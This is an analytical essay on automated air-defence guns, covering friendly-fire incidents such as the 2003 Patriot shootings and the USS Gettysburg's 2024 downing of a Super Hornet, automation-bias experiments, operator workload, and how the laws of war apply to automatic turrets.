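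In the 1991 Gulf War, air defence crews switched to automatic because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to take part in every step. The Army was very pleased with the results, but Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning about over-reliance on automation in air defence, but the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. After the shootings of 2003, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

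The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board had both criticised the training in similar terms long before Hawley's essay appeared. Their support matters because Hawley had predicted an accident and so had a motive to see one as proof that he was right. His most provocative claim is that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with someone at the controls. The Tornado's loss fits this claim fairly well. The crew had a minute to make a genuine decision, but their training, rules and screen all led them towards the same answer. Experiments on automation bias, covered in the next section, can test the claim more directly.

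*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how armed forces buy and develop software. The Patriot shootings are one of its four cases, along with the cruiser USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. This explanation is compatible with Hawley's, since the Patriot crews in 2003 were supervising engagement logic borrowed from a system built for a very different purpose.

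The Army has since taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not made the training much longer, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

The Tornado's crew died partly because a battery had no data link. Twenty-one years later, the cruiser USS Gettysburg had a data link and several other ways to identify friendly aircraft, but the ship's crew didn't realise how poorly they were working.

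In December 2024 the ship was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, defending against missiles and drones from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation of what followed and gives times in Greenwich Mean Time.

| Time, 21 December | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier launches planned air strikes |
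| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data link that joins the ships and jets, is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and the Navy reassigns strike jets to air defence |
| 23:25–23:26 | Gettysburg fires a missile at each of two returning F/A-18 Super Hornets, hitting one and narrowly missing the other |
| Almost five minutes from 23:25 | The battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

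Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. The missile meant for the second jet passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

Link 16 had come back more than two hours before the shooting, so the long outage can't be the whole explanation. The link had been deteriorating for weeks, and Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes faults in almost all the systems that might have compensated. IFF information on the ship's displays was out of date or missing, and the IFF replies did not match properly with the tracks the ships shared. The cruiser's own radar had limitations, and a radar aircraft that should have helped also had problems. Business Insider reports that the ship's ability to share tracking and identification with others had degraded significantly.

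Failing to match a transponder reply to the right radar track can get people killed. Even if a jet's transponder replies correctly and the radar tracks the jet correctly, software that fails to match the two will show a friendly reply in one place on the screen and an unidentified aircraft in another.

The crew wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they concluded that anything still flying towards the carrier was not friendly. Gettysburg's system listed the two jets as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first jet hit was a Super Hornet fitted out to refuel other aircraft, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

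Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The Washington Times (2025) reports that operators who had just come on shift did not know about the IFF fault, and that several pieces of information on board showed the jets were friendly. A system that has clearly failed may be safer than one that partly works, because a crew with a blank screen knows to ask someone. On Gettysburg, the jets looked hostile because a faulty identification system did not label them as friendly.

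On the carrier, the strike group's legal officer saw the colour for friendly aircraft on tracks that somebody had earlier identified as a missile. A pilot or crew member then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible mistake reached many people over the network, but none of them ordered a cease-fire. Because the two launches took place within about a minute, a prompt order might well have come too late for the jet that the missile hit, but it would have protected the third jet and any others on their way home.

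*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a U.S. Fleet Forces Command press release, attributes the shooting to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention Link 16 or IFF. The training explanation and the technical one both have some merit. The cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, and a crew that had practised more with the carrier's jets might have noticed that something was wrong. But better cohesion would not have restored the missing label on the screen, and the strike group had left the IFF faults largely unaddressed for weeks. The Navy relieved Gettysburg's captain in January 2025.

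According to published accounts, people, not software, decided to fire. The Gettysburg incident is therefore evidence of how little a human in the loop can help when shared information is wrong.

### Phalanx guns at sea

The Phalanx, the automatic naval gun from which many land turrets descend, has also had accidents. In February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett was protecting the battleship USS Missouri in the Gulf. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, the British destroyer HMS Exeter saw smoke ashore and warned the other ships that an Iraqi missile was probably on its way. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. Missouri fired chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship, and it drifted down between the two American ships. Jarrett's Phalanx, which the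 crew had already set to engage automatically, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of the bullets hit Missouri.

Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* reports four hits and no injuries, puts the battleship 3 to 5 km away, and places the incident during an attack earlier that day, when Iraq actually fired two missiles at the ships. The War Zone's account seems more reliable, partly because it draws on the Navy's official statement, which reported "superficial damage". In both accounts, the crews' precautions were sensible but led to an accident because an automatic gun misidentified a friendly countermeasure as a threat. If The War Zone is right about the timing, the incident also began with a false alarm that one ship passed to the others.

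Five years later, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for the ship's gunners during an exercise west of Hawaii. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on news and unofficial sources, gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots and puts the two-metre-long target about 5.5 to 6 km behind it. At that speed, the target would have reached any given point a little over 30 seconds after the aircraft. The crew had to keep the gun from firing until the aircraft was clear, then let it fire at the target, which followed almost the same path.

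A Japanese warship's gun shot down a U.S. Navy plane instead of hitting its intended target. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the gun had a rate of fire of 3,000 rounds a minute and that the sky was clear. The aviators ejected, and the Japanese crew rescued them.

The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported the next day that a Japanese naval official had suggested a mechanical problem. In October, the official investigation blamed errors by the gunnery officer and the captain, according to the newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The investigators' conclusion deserves more weight than a guess made within hours. Still, the exercise relied on people to get the timing right with a gun that targets fast objects approaching the ship, and the A-6 fit that description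 much better than the target behind it.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at the Lohatla training centre. The gun was an Oerlikon with two 35 mm barrels and computerised controls. News outlets around the world soon covered the shooting as a story about a killer robot.

An early report, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), described a gun that swung wildly, sprayed hundreds of explosive shells and stopped only after emptying two 250-round magazines. Four days after the accident, Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota told parliament that the burst had lasted one-eighth of a second, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). The two accounts can't both be right, because firing 500 shells in an eighth of a second would require a rate of 4,000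 a second, about 80 times that of the Phalanx. The minister's figure is more credible, though it came from the institution whose gun killed the soldiers.

People proposed at least three causes:

- A software fault. Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) relayed a report that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control but was operating that way, after upgrades in which Oerlikon played no part. A critic quoted by MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* suspected that rushed funding had led to shortcuts in testing the upgrades.
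- A jammed shell. Jim O'Halloran of the defence publisher Jane's suggested that a shell had gone off in the breech and ignited the other ammunition, which could have sent the turret spinning. "It is not a robot gone out of control," he said in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).
- A fault in the part that switches the gun between hand and motor drive. This is close to what the official inquiries concluded.

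Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported in January that a military board and the police had both blamed a mechanical failure in the selector lever for Gun 124's hand and motor drive. Both ruled out software and human negligence. An army has some reason to prefer a mechanical explanation to one that blames a badly tested upgrade, but the police reached the same conclusion, and technicians had finished repairing the gun immediately before the accident. Suspicion of the software rested mainly on what could have gone wrong. The Lohatla accident is therefore a poor example of a software failure, although people still sometimes cite it as one.

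Such a short burst could kill so many people because of how the guns were laid out. Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, facing north. To fire at its neighbours, a gun had to turn about 90 degrees from north. A device that cut off the firing circuit whenever the barrel pointed more than, say, 45 degrees from north would have protected the line from both a stuck lever and a software fault, as long as it worked independently of the lever and the software.

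### Where a gun must not fire

A gun's safe firing sector is the range of directions in which it may shoot. Engineers can enforce the sector's limits with metal stops that block the mount, switches that cut the firing circuit, or software that compares the barrel's direction with a map. Stops and switches are crude, but they don't depend on identifying the target.

That makes them valuable at sea, where the gun's software could not distinguish chaff from a missile. A ship 270 metres long, seen side-on from 4 km, fills about 4 degrees of the horizon. Jarrett could have closed a sector of 10 degrees around Missouri and kept 97% of the horizon open. But Missouri was the ship most likely to come under attack, and Jarrett's gun could not have fired at a missile approaching from Missouri's far side. Similarly, a turret beside a bridge in Kyiv could not fire at a low drone coming in over a block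 of flats if that sector were closed.

Ships and aircraft also move, so the gun needs a link that reports their positions in order to move their closed sectors with them. An aircraft at 340 knots travels about 1.7 km in ten seconds. If its position report is ten seconds old, a narrow closed sector may no longer cover the aircraft, leaving the gun able to fire at it. Older reports require larger sectors, which eventually leave the gun almost nowhere to fire.

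Air forces use a simpler version, the safe return corridor, which the Defense Science Board recommended after the Patriot shootings. Aircraft return along an agreed route where the batteries hold fire. The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but the planners hadn't accounted for the Patriots' positions and likely arcs of fire, so its safe route led through a battery's field of fire.

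### Which accidents would linking prevent?

The causes fall into four groups, though most of the accidents had more than one.

| Cause | Accidents | Likely effect of linking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Tornado, Missouri | Better, if other units add information of their own |
| False or badly matched shared track | F/A-18, Gettysburg | Worse |
| No effective safe sector | Tornado, Missouri, Yugiri, Lohatla | Better for moving friends, if their positions are fresh |
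| Mechanical fault | Lohatla | Little effect on the fault |

Linking weapons in a network can help correct a misclassified target when someone else on the network has better information. The battery that shot down the Tornado had only its own radar and an unanswered identification query, while controllers elsewhere had information about coalition flights. By contrast, the ships off Kuwait in 1991 were already sharing warnings by voice, and the warning they shared was wrong.

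A false shared track does more harm in a larger network, because the backup launchers that help the network shoot down real missiles also make it more likely to fire at missiles that don't exist. When the tactical director ordered launchers made ready, the order went to several batteries and the first available launcher fired. If the battalion had controlled only one launcher and that launcher had been out of action, it would not have fired. With several, at least one was very likely to work.

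Designers can limit this by requiring each weapon to confirm a shared track with its own sensor before firing, as a turret does when its camera has to find the drone. That check would probably have stopped a gun from firing at the false missile of 2003, because its camera would have shown only empty sky. It would not have protected the jets that the cruiser Gettysburg fired on, because they were real and the crew needed to know whose they were.

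Linked weapons also need to show their operators how old and how complete the information is. If a turret loses contact with the IFF network, every aircraft on its screen should be labeled something like "not checked", to distinguish it from "checked, no reply". The Patriot crew in Kuwait and the sailors on Gettysburg both treated the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility.

When a gun has a mechanical fault, the one real advantage of linking is that fewer people have to stand near the gun. Remote operation might have saved soldiers at Lohatla, but only if the neighbouring guns had also been uncrewed. A remote operator could not have stopped the burst, because nobody can react in an eighth of a second.

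### Manual weapons kill friends too

Defenders of automatic weapons can reply that people also shoot their own side by mistake when no automatic weapon is involved. Patriots killed three allied aviators in the 2003 Iraq war, but the British Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* records that in the same war a British Challenger tank fired on another near Basra, killing two soldiers, and that three days later an American A-10 aircraft killed another British soldier. In 1991 an American aircraft killed seven US Marines in a light armoured vehicle during the battle of Khafji, according to a chronology published by GulfLINK. In the third Patriot incident of 2003, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

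In March 2026, during fighting with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reported at the time that US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences. However, Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down all three with three missiles, and that Kuwaiti forces had declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. If the pilot was acting on that label, a shared mistake may have contributed even though a person aimed and fired. Gordon's *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (2026) reports that another American fighter probably shot down a US F-16 near Iran on 4 December.

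These cases are a fair answer to anyone who thinks that a human trigger finger is enough to protect friends. They don't establish that automatic weapons are as safe as manual ones, or safer, because that would take comparable rates. Patriot's record in 2003 shows how much a rate depends on the choice of denominator:

| Two friendly aircraft shot down, out of | Rate |
|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18% |
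| 41,000 coalition sorties | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 2.5 million possible encounters between a sortie and a battery | Less than 1 in a million |

Hawley calculates the Patriot's friendly-fire rate from its 11 engagements, two with friendly jets and nine with Iraqi missiles, which gives 18%. The Defense Science Board pointed instead to the millions of possible encounters between aircraft and batteries. There would be that many if each of the 41,000 sorties could meet each of the roughly 60 batteries once, and the rate would then be about one in a million. Critics of automation will prefer the first figure and manufacturers the second. Both are correct, but no comparable rates exist for tanks or A-10s, because nobody counted how often, for example, a Challenger crew saw another British tank and held fire.

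Even the 18% is very uncertain. With two cases in 11, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 2% to 52%. That calculation assumes that the engagements were independent, but they weren't, because commanders changed the procedure after the first shooting and the change helped cause the second.

Armies also use automatic weapons for different tasks than manual ones. They switch a Patriot to automatic because ballistic missiles leave people too little time to react, so its mistakes occur in situations where a manual crew might also have shot the wrong aircraft, or missed the missile. A safety record means little without the number of real attacks that got through. After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force required the batteries to get its permission before firing, even in self-defence. The batteries shot down no more friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that the rule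 left too little time to stop a ballistic missile, and that luckily no more came.

A fairer comparison would test automatic and manual crews on the same recorded tracks of friends and enemies, including some with broken transponders, and count both the friends they shot and the attackers they let through. Armies could also publish how often a weapon's software classes a friendly aircraft as hostile when nobody fires. Those near misses must be far more common than shootings, and they would reveal a fault in the criteria or the shared tracks before it killed anyone.

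## What a human confirmation is worth

Before an operator in Kyiv confirms a shot, software has found the drone, tracked it and aimed the gun. An operator who always confirms only adds a delay. Confirmation makes the gun safer only if operators sometimes refuse, and refuse mostly when the software is wrong.

Suppose an operator rejects 90% of the birds that the software mistakes for drones, but also 5% of the real drones. In the earlier example of a season with 95 true alerts and 100 false ones, the operator spares 90 birds and lets about five drones through. In a mass attack with 95 drones and one bird, the operator probably spares the bird but still lets about five drones through. The check is then worthwhile only if firing on the wrong object would be much worse than missing a drone, as it would be if the object were a friendly aircraft.

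A human check can also make a good system worse. In five face-matching experiments described in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people tended to overturn the software's correct decisions while failing to correct its errors. They did better with the software than without it, but worse than the software would have done alone.

### What a real check needs

To check the software's classification, an operator needs information that the software hasn't already used. A camera picture with a box marked "drone" is the same picture the software has just classified, and if it is blurred, the operator can seldom see more in it. A flight plan, or word from the Air Force about its own aircraft, can reveal a mistake that isn't visible in the picture.

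The operator also needs time to look and enough knowledge of the software to know when to doubt it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* says that users' misunderstanding of a system's abilities and limits contributes significantly to harm. It adds that interfaces can encourage even highly trained pilots to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Knowledge doesn't always help, however. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, the Patriot crews of 2003 followed the system's threat labels even though they had noticed that some displays were wrong.

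Finally, operators must be free to refuse. They are under pressure to approve, because everybody will know if a wrong refusal lets a warhead hit a power station. Wrongly approving fire at a bird only wastes some ammunition, and probably nobody asks about it. An employer who counts only drones shot down will make this pressure stronger.

### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people have little to check the machine against. Participants saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person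 did this 12 times.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kill decisions reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot disagreed in only half the rounds, and people nearly always kept their answer when it agreed. Over all rounds, the random advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

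Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, and in the online experiment they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Deferring would have been sensible if the robot had been that much better. Their mistake was to believe it was without evidence, even though the robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong. They were somewhat less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy".

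After the symbol disappeared, nothing in the picture indicated the right answer, so participants had to rely on their memory of a fraction-of-a-second glimpse. The task was more like approving a shot in fog than in clear weather. The researchers say it does not model real military procedures.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy, in 10 or 7 seconds, by features they could check themselves. After five practice rounds, each person did ten test rounds. In most of these, they received advice after their first answer. The experimenters attributed the advice to a human analyst or an AI, described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

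People changed their answers 23% of the time. Half the advice was right and half was wrong, so it must have contradicted about half of the first answers, however accurate those answers were. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser supported, they changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements. Many of those changes were corrections, so this figure isn't a rate of automation bias.

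Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than those with the least or the most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The difference is modest, but an introductory course on the turret's software might make operators trust it more without teaching them when it fails.

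### Results from cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets changed their answers to follow wrong advice 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the comparison group. The cadets had less need of advice because they were better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice against 52%. Even after allowing for this and other differences, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the times they received it, against 18% for the comparison group.

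Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Operators need this kind of skepticism toward less-tested systems. In Defense One (2026), Horowitz said the result suggests that training against automation bias could work. It may, but the difference could also come from how West Point selects its students or from the three years between the two surveys.

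Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. They call this algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to follow software even when it is right. These figures are probably too high. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, which is close to the roughly 524 easy rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have had. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and the advice agreed.

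Better evidence of aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting aid. Its co-author Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information removed the difference. The study found no automation bias. However, soldiers who distrust software in general may reject its good recommendations along with its bad ones, so their wariness doesn't show that they would catch its errors.

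People may also behave differently in a war than in a study. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether participants acted differently because they were under scrutiny. The reader noted that the study cites reports that Israeli operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve targets from Lavender, a system that suggested people to attack in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think these early reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept, which would make that choice, made before any operator saw a name, the important human decision.

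*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a gun turret, an Australian study in which trainee officers played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers 500 metres away. The trainees watched filmed scenes in which somebody appeared and produced a weapon, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some scenes had a correct AI label, some had a wrong one and some had none.

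The labels had no significant effect. The 54 trainees who saw clear video chose correctly 77.6% of the time, and the 27 who saw darker, blurred video did so 69.4% of the time. With so few people in the second group, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The trainees' errors about people holding cameras are more worrying and have little to do with AI. For a person in military clothing with a wrong label in clear video, the researchers estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision if the person held a rifle, but only 32% if the person held a camera. At that rate, the trainees would have shot about two-thirds of such people with cameras. The researchers attribute these errors to the camera's unusual shape, but people near a real border fence carry unusual objects too. Only ten of the 81 trainees had operated a remote weapon before.

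A human adviser may sway operators just as much as a machine does. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. About 48% changed their judgment after advice, whichever kind of adviser they had. The dilemma had no right answer, so the study can't show whether the advice made their judgments worse. But it suggests that an operator who hears "hostile" from a commander may be about as easy to sway as one who reads it on a screen.

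The rates among lay people probably overstate what trained operators would do with a clear picture. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work. Other studies with experts and realistic tasks did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker. Many of the stronger results came from paid online workers with no stake in the answer.

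However, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 finding that experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation raised no alert. For a turret operator, that would mean overlooking a drone the software hadn't flagged. Neither aircraft experiment tested this, because participants always gave a first answer before receiving advice, whereas in Kyiv the software's judgment comes first.

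Operators also work at night. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* tested software that points out possible undersea threats. The software did not improve participants' performance during their alert hours, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

### The time budget

A jet drone flying at 500 km/h is in range for only about 14 seconds. If a careful check takes four seconds, one operator can check three drones that arrive together. A fourth gets past, or the operator approves firing on it without looking.

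| Range of the gun | Speed of the drones | Time in range | Drones one operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 180 km/h | 40 seconds | 10 |
| 2 km | 500 km/h | 14 seconds | 3 |
| 1 km | 500 km/h | 7 seconds | 1 |
| 500 m | 180 km/h | 10 seconds | 2 |
| 500 m | 500 km/h | 3.6 seconds | 0 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because a drone flying at 500 km/h is only about 330 metres from the gun when the operator finishes the third check, and the gun still has to fire. Four seconds is also less than the 7 or 10 seconds Horowitz and Kahn allowed for a single aircraft.

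Linked sensors can give the operator more time. If the operator gets a usable picture while the drones are still 4 km away, the time available doubles to 29 seconds, enough for seven checks. Adding operators also helps, but armies link their guns partly so that they need fewer people.

The log records the same button press whether or not the operator examined the target before approving it. Investigators could learn more from the time between presses. An operator who approved four targets in three seconds can't have examined each one.

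### How many guns one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the usual formula, which Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. A robot that works alone for 56 seconds and then needs four seconds of attention gives a fan-out of 15.

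Measured fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage at once, depends heavily on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites a simulated search task in which adding robots brought little benefit beyond about eight, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work with eight to 12. In a demanding search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of only 1.66, which rose to 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself.

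Turrets look much easier to supervise, because an idle gun requires no attention. If each turret requires one four-second check every ten minutes, the formula gives a fan-out of 150. By that measure, the few operators in the Kyiv command post could easily run dozens of guns.

But the formula uses averages, and attackers choose when their drones arrive. Suppose 30 fast drones come within range of an operator's guns in an hour. The operator can check all of them if they arrive two minutes apart, but only nine if they arrive in three groups of ten. The other 21 either get past the guns or are approved as targets without being checked. Checking all 30 would take two minutes in either case, so a manager who looked only at the average workload would think the operator had almost nothing to do. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots would occupy one person for 8.5% to 30.8%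 of the time, but it likewise cautions that its averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times."

Switching between screens also takes time. In pilot tests for *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on fleets of inspection drones, people needed about five seconds to understand a drone's situation before taking manual control. If turret operators needed that long for each new camera view, a four-second check would take nine seconds, and one operator could check only one fast drone in a group.

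### Three forms of approval

Armies can put a person's decision at different points:

| Form | What the person controls | When it becomes nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | Whether the gun fires at this object | Alerts come faster than checks, or the operator sees only what the software used |
| Approval of a zone and a period | Where, when and at which class of object guns may fire | The zone is too large to know what is in it, or officers renew the permission by routine |
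| Supervision with a veto | Which engagements to stop | The gun fires before the operator can judge the target, or the link fails |

Approval and veto lead to different results when ten fast objects arrive together and one is a friendly interceptor drone. Assume there are enough guns for all ten. If the operator must approve each target, a careful one checks three and the guns can't fire at the other seven, so most of the attackers get through. With a veto, the guns fire at everything the operator doesn't stop. If the operator has time to check only three, picked at random, there is a 70% chance that the friendly drone is among the seven unchecked objects. Designers could make the guns wait five seconds for a veto, but that would use about a third of the 14 seconds available.

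Approving a zone protects the friendly drone only if the commander knew about the drone beforehand. The approval can still be a real decision. If a commander checks that nothing friendly is due over a stretch of river, then allows fire at fast drones there for 20 minutes, the commander is using information that no turret camera provides. Permission to fire over a whole city until further notice would involve much less judgment, because the commander can't know what will fly there.

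In the Kyiv arrangement, Air Command gives permission and then the operator presses a button. The two steps together are better than either alone because each can catch mistakes the other can't. Air Command knows where the pilots are, and the operator can see that a target is a flock of birds. In a mass attack, the operator's check becomes a formality before Air Command's does.

### Would permission spread from drones to people?

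There is a good case for more autonomy when the targets are attack drones. A delay of a few seconds can prevent the gun from hitting the drone, and during an air-raid alert few civilian objects look like a fast drone flying towards a power station. Most of the objects worth sparing are the defending side's own aircraft and interceptors, which Air Command can identify better than an operator with a camera. Requiring a button press for every drone may therefore lead to more deaths on the ground while saving few lives in the air. The argument is weaker when there is no air-raid alert, and for slow quadcopters that both sides fly.

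Critics answer that speed makes supervision worse. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, which concerns drones that accompany fighter jets, warns that a pilot rushing through a list of targets might not notice that a civilian aircraft has been mislabelled. Critics also fear that an army used to automatic fire at drones will extend it to vehicles and people. This could require little technical work, since a mount and camera that follow a drone can follow a lorry, and the owner may only need to change which classes the software accepts. A unit losing soldiers at the front would have a strong reason to ask for this change.

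In a related argument about software that recommends targets, Shereshevsky says that the laws of war permit attacks on many targets but don't require them, and that armies have held back partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. To illustrate, he compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with software that produces 50 a day, or about 180 times as many. The same reviewers would then have about 1/180 of the time for each target. He says the argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether armies would destroy less without such software.

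There is little public evidence that permission to fire automatically has spread from drones to people. Interfax-Ukraine's report on the front-line turret names only drones as targets, and Inshe.tv adds only cruise missiles for the guns in Kyiv. The guns in Korea and Gaza were aimed at people long before Ukraine's drone turrets existed, and most accounts say a person approved each shot. The Phalanx did bring automatic fire from ships to bases in Iraq, but its targets there were rockets and mortar shells.

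There is better evidence that the equipment spreads. Israel planned to install remotely operated gun towers, like those on the Gaza fence, at settlement entrances in the West Bank. The guns would cover more places where people pass, but the reports don't say that the plan removes the human decision to fire. Armies rarely publish their firing rules, so a change could go unnoticed for years.

The critics' prediction is therefore plausible but unproven, and it gives armies a reason to separate the two permissions physically. A mechanical stop could keep the barrel pointing well above the horizon whenever the gun can fire without approval. The gun could not then hit people or vehicles on flat ground nearby, whatever the software's settings. But it also could not fire automatically at low-flying drones, which are often the easiest to hit, so its crew would soon have a reason to remove the stop.

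## What the law and military policy require

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the laws of war apply to every shot a turret fires in an armed conflict, whether a person or software picked the target. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Ukraine, Russia and both Koreas have joined it. The United States and Israel have not, but they accept its basic rules on attacks as customary law, which binds all states.

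### Two guns under the laws of war

These rules affect a turret that fires at attack drones over a city very differently from one that fires at people crossing a line.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on enemy fighters, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objects. A Shahed in flight is a weapon, so using the drone gun breaks this rule only if it fires at something else, such as an airliner. Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners when Russia invaded in 2022, which removes most of that danger.

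A person crossing a line may be a civilian, and the Protocol requires armies to treat people as civilians when in doubt. The designers of the Korean SGR-A1 instead presumed that anyone crossing was a combatant. They had some grounds for this, because the DMZ is nearly empty and some states, including Britain, apply the Protocol's rule only when the doubt is substantial. Presuming that people are combatants would be much harder to defend at the Gaza fence, where the person crossing could be a farmer, who is still a civilian even if he ignores a sign telling him to keep out.

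When there is no fighting, the stricter rules for police may apply instead. A guard may then shoot to kill only if nothing else will protect someone's life, so even correctly recognising a smuggler would not justify firing.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This rule is often harder to apply to a gun that shoots down drones than to one that shoots at people. One aimed shot at a lone figure in a field endangers few bystanders, while a burst over a city sends dozens of heavy bullets over homes and may bring down a live warhead. The military advantage also depends on where the drone is going, and the gun's software may lack that information. Commanders can make much of this judgment beforehand by barring fire in the directions where stray bullets would do the most harm. The Protocol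 counts defensive fire as an attack and covers attacks in any territory, which suggests that the rule also protects a defender's own citizens, though lawyers can dispute this.

Those who plan or decide on an attack must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. An operator has only seconds to check a jet drone, so a quick press of a button may be all that is feasible. When a person is walking towards a fence, the operator often has several minutes, and a quick press would fall well short of what is feasible. The duty to call off an attack is also a legal argument against letting a gun keep firing after its link fails, because nobody can then stop it.

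The Protocol forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender or are defenceless because of wounds, provided they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. This has little bearing on drones, although a crew must not fire at a pilot parachuting from a damaged aircraft.

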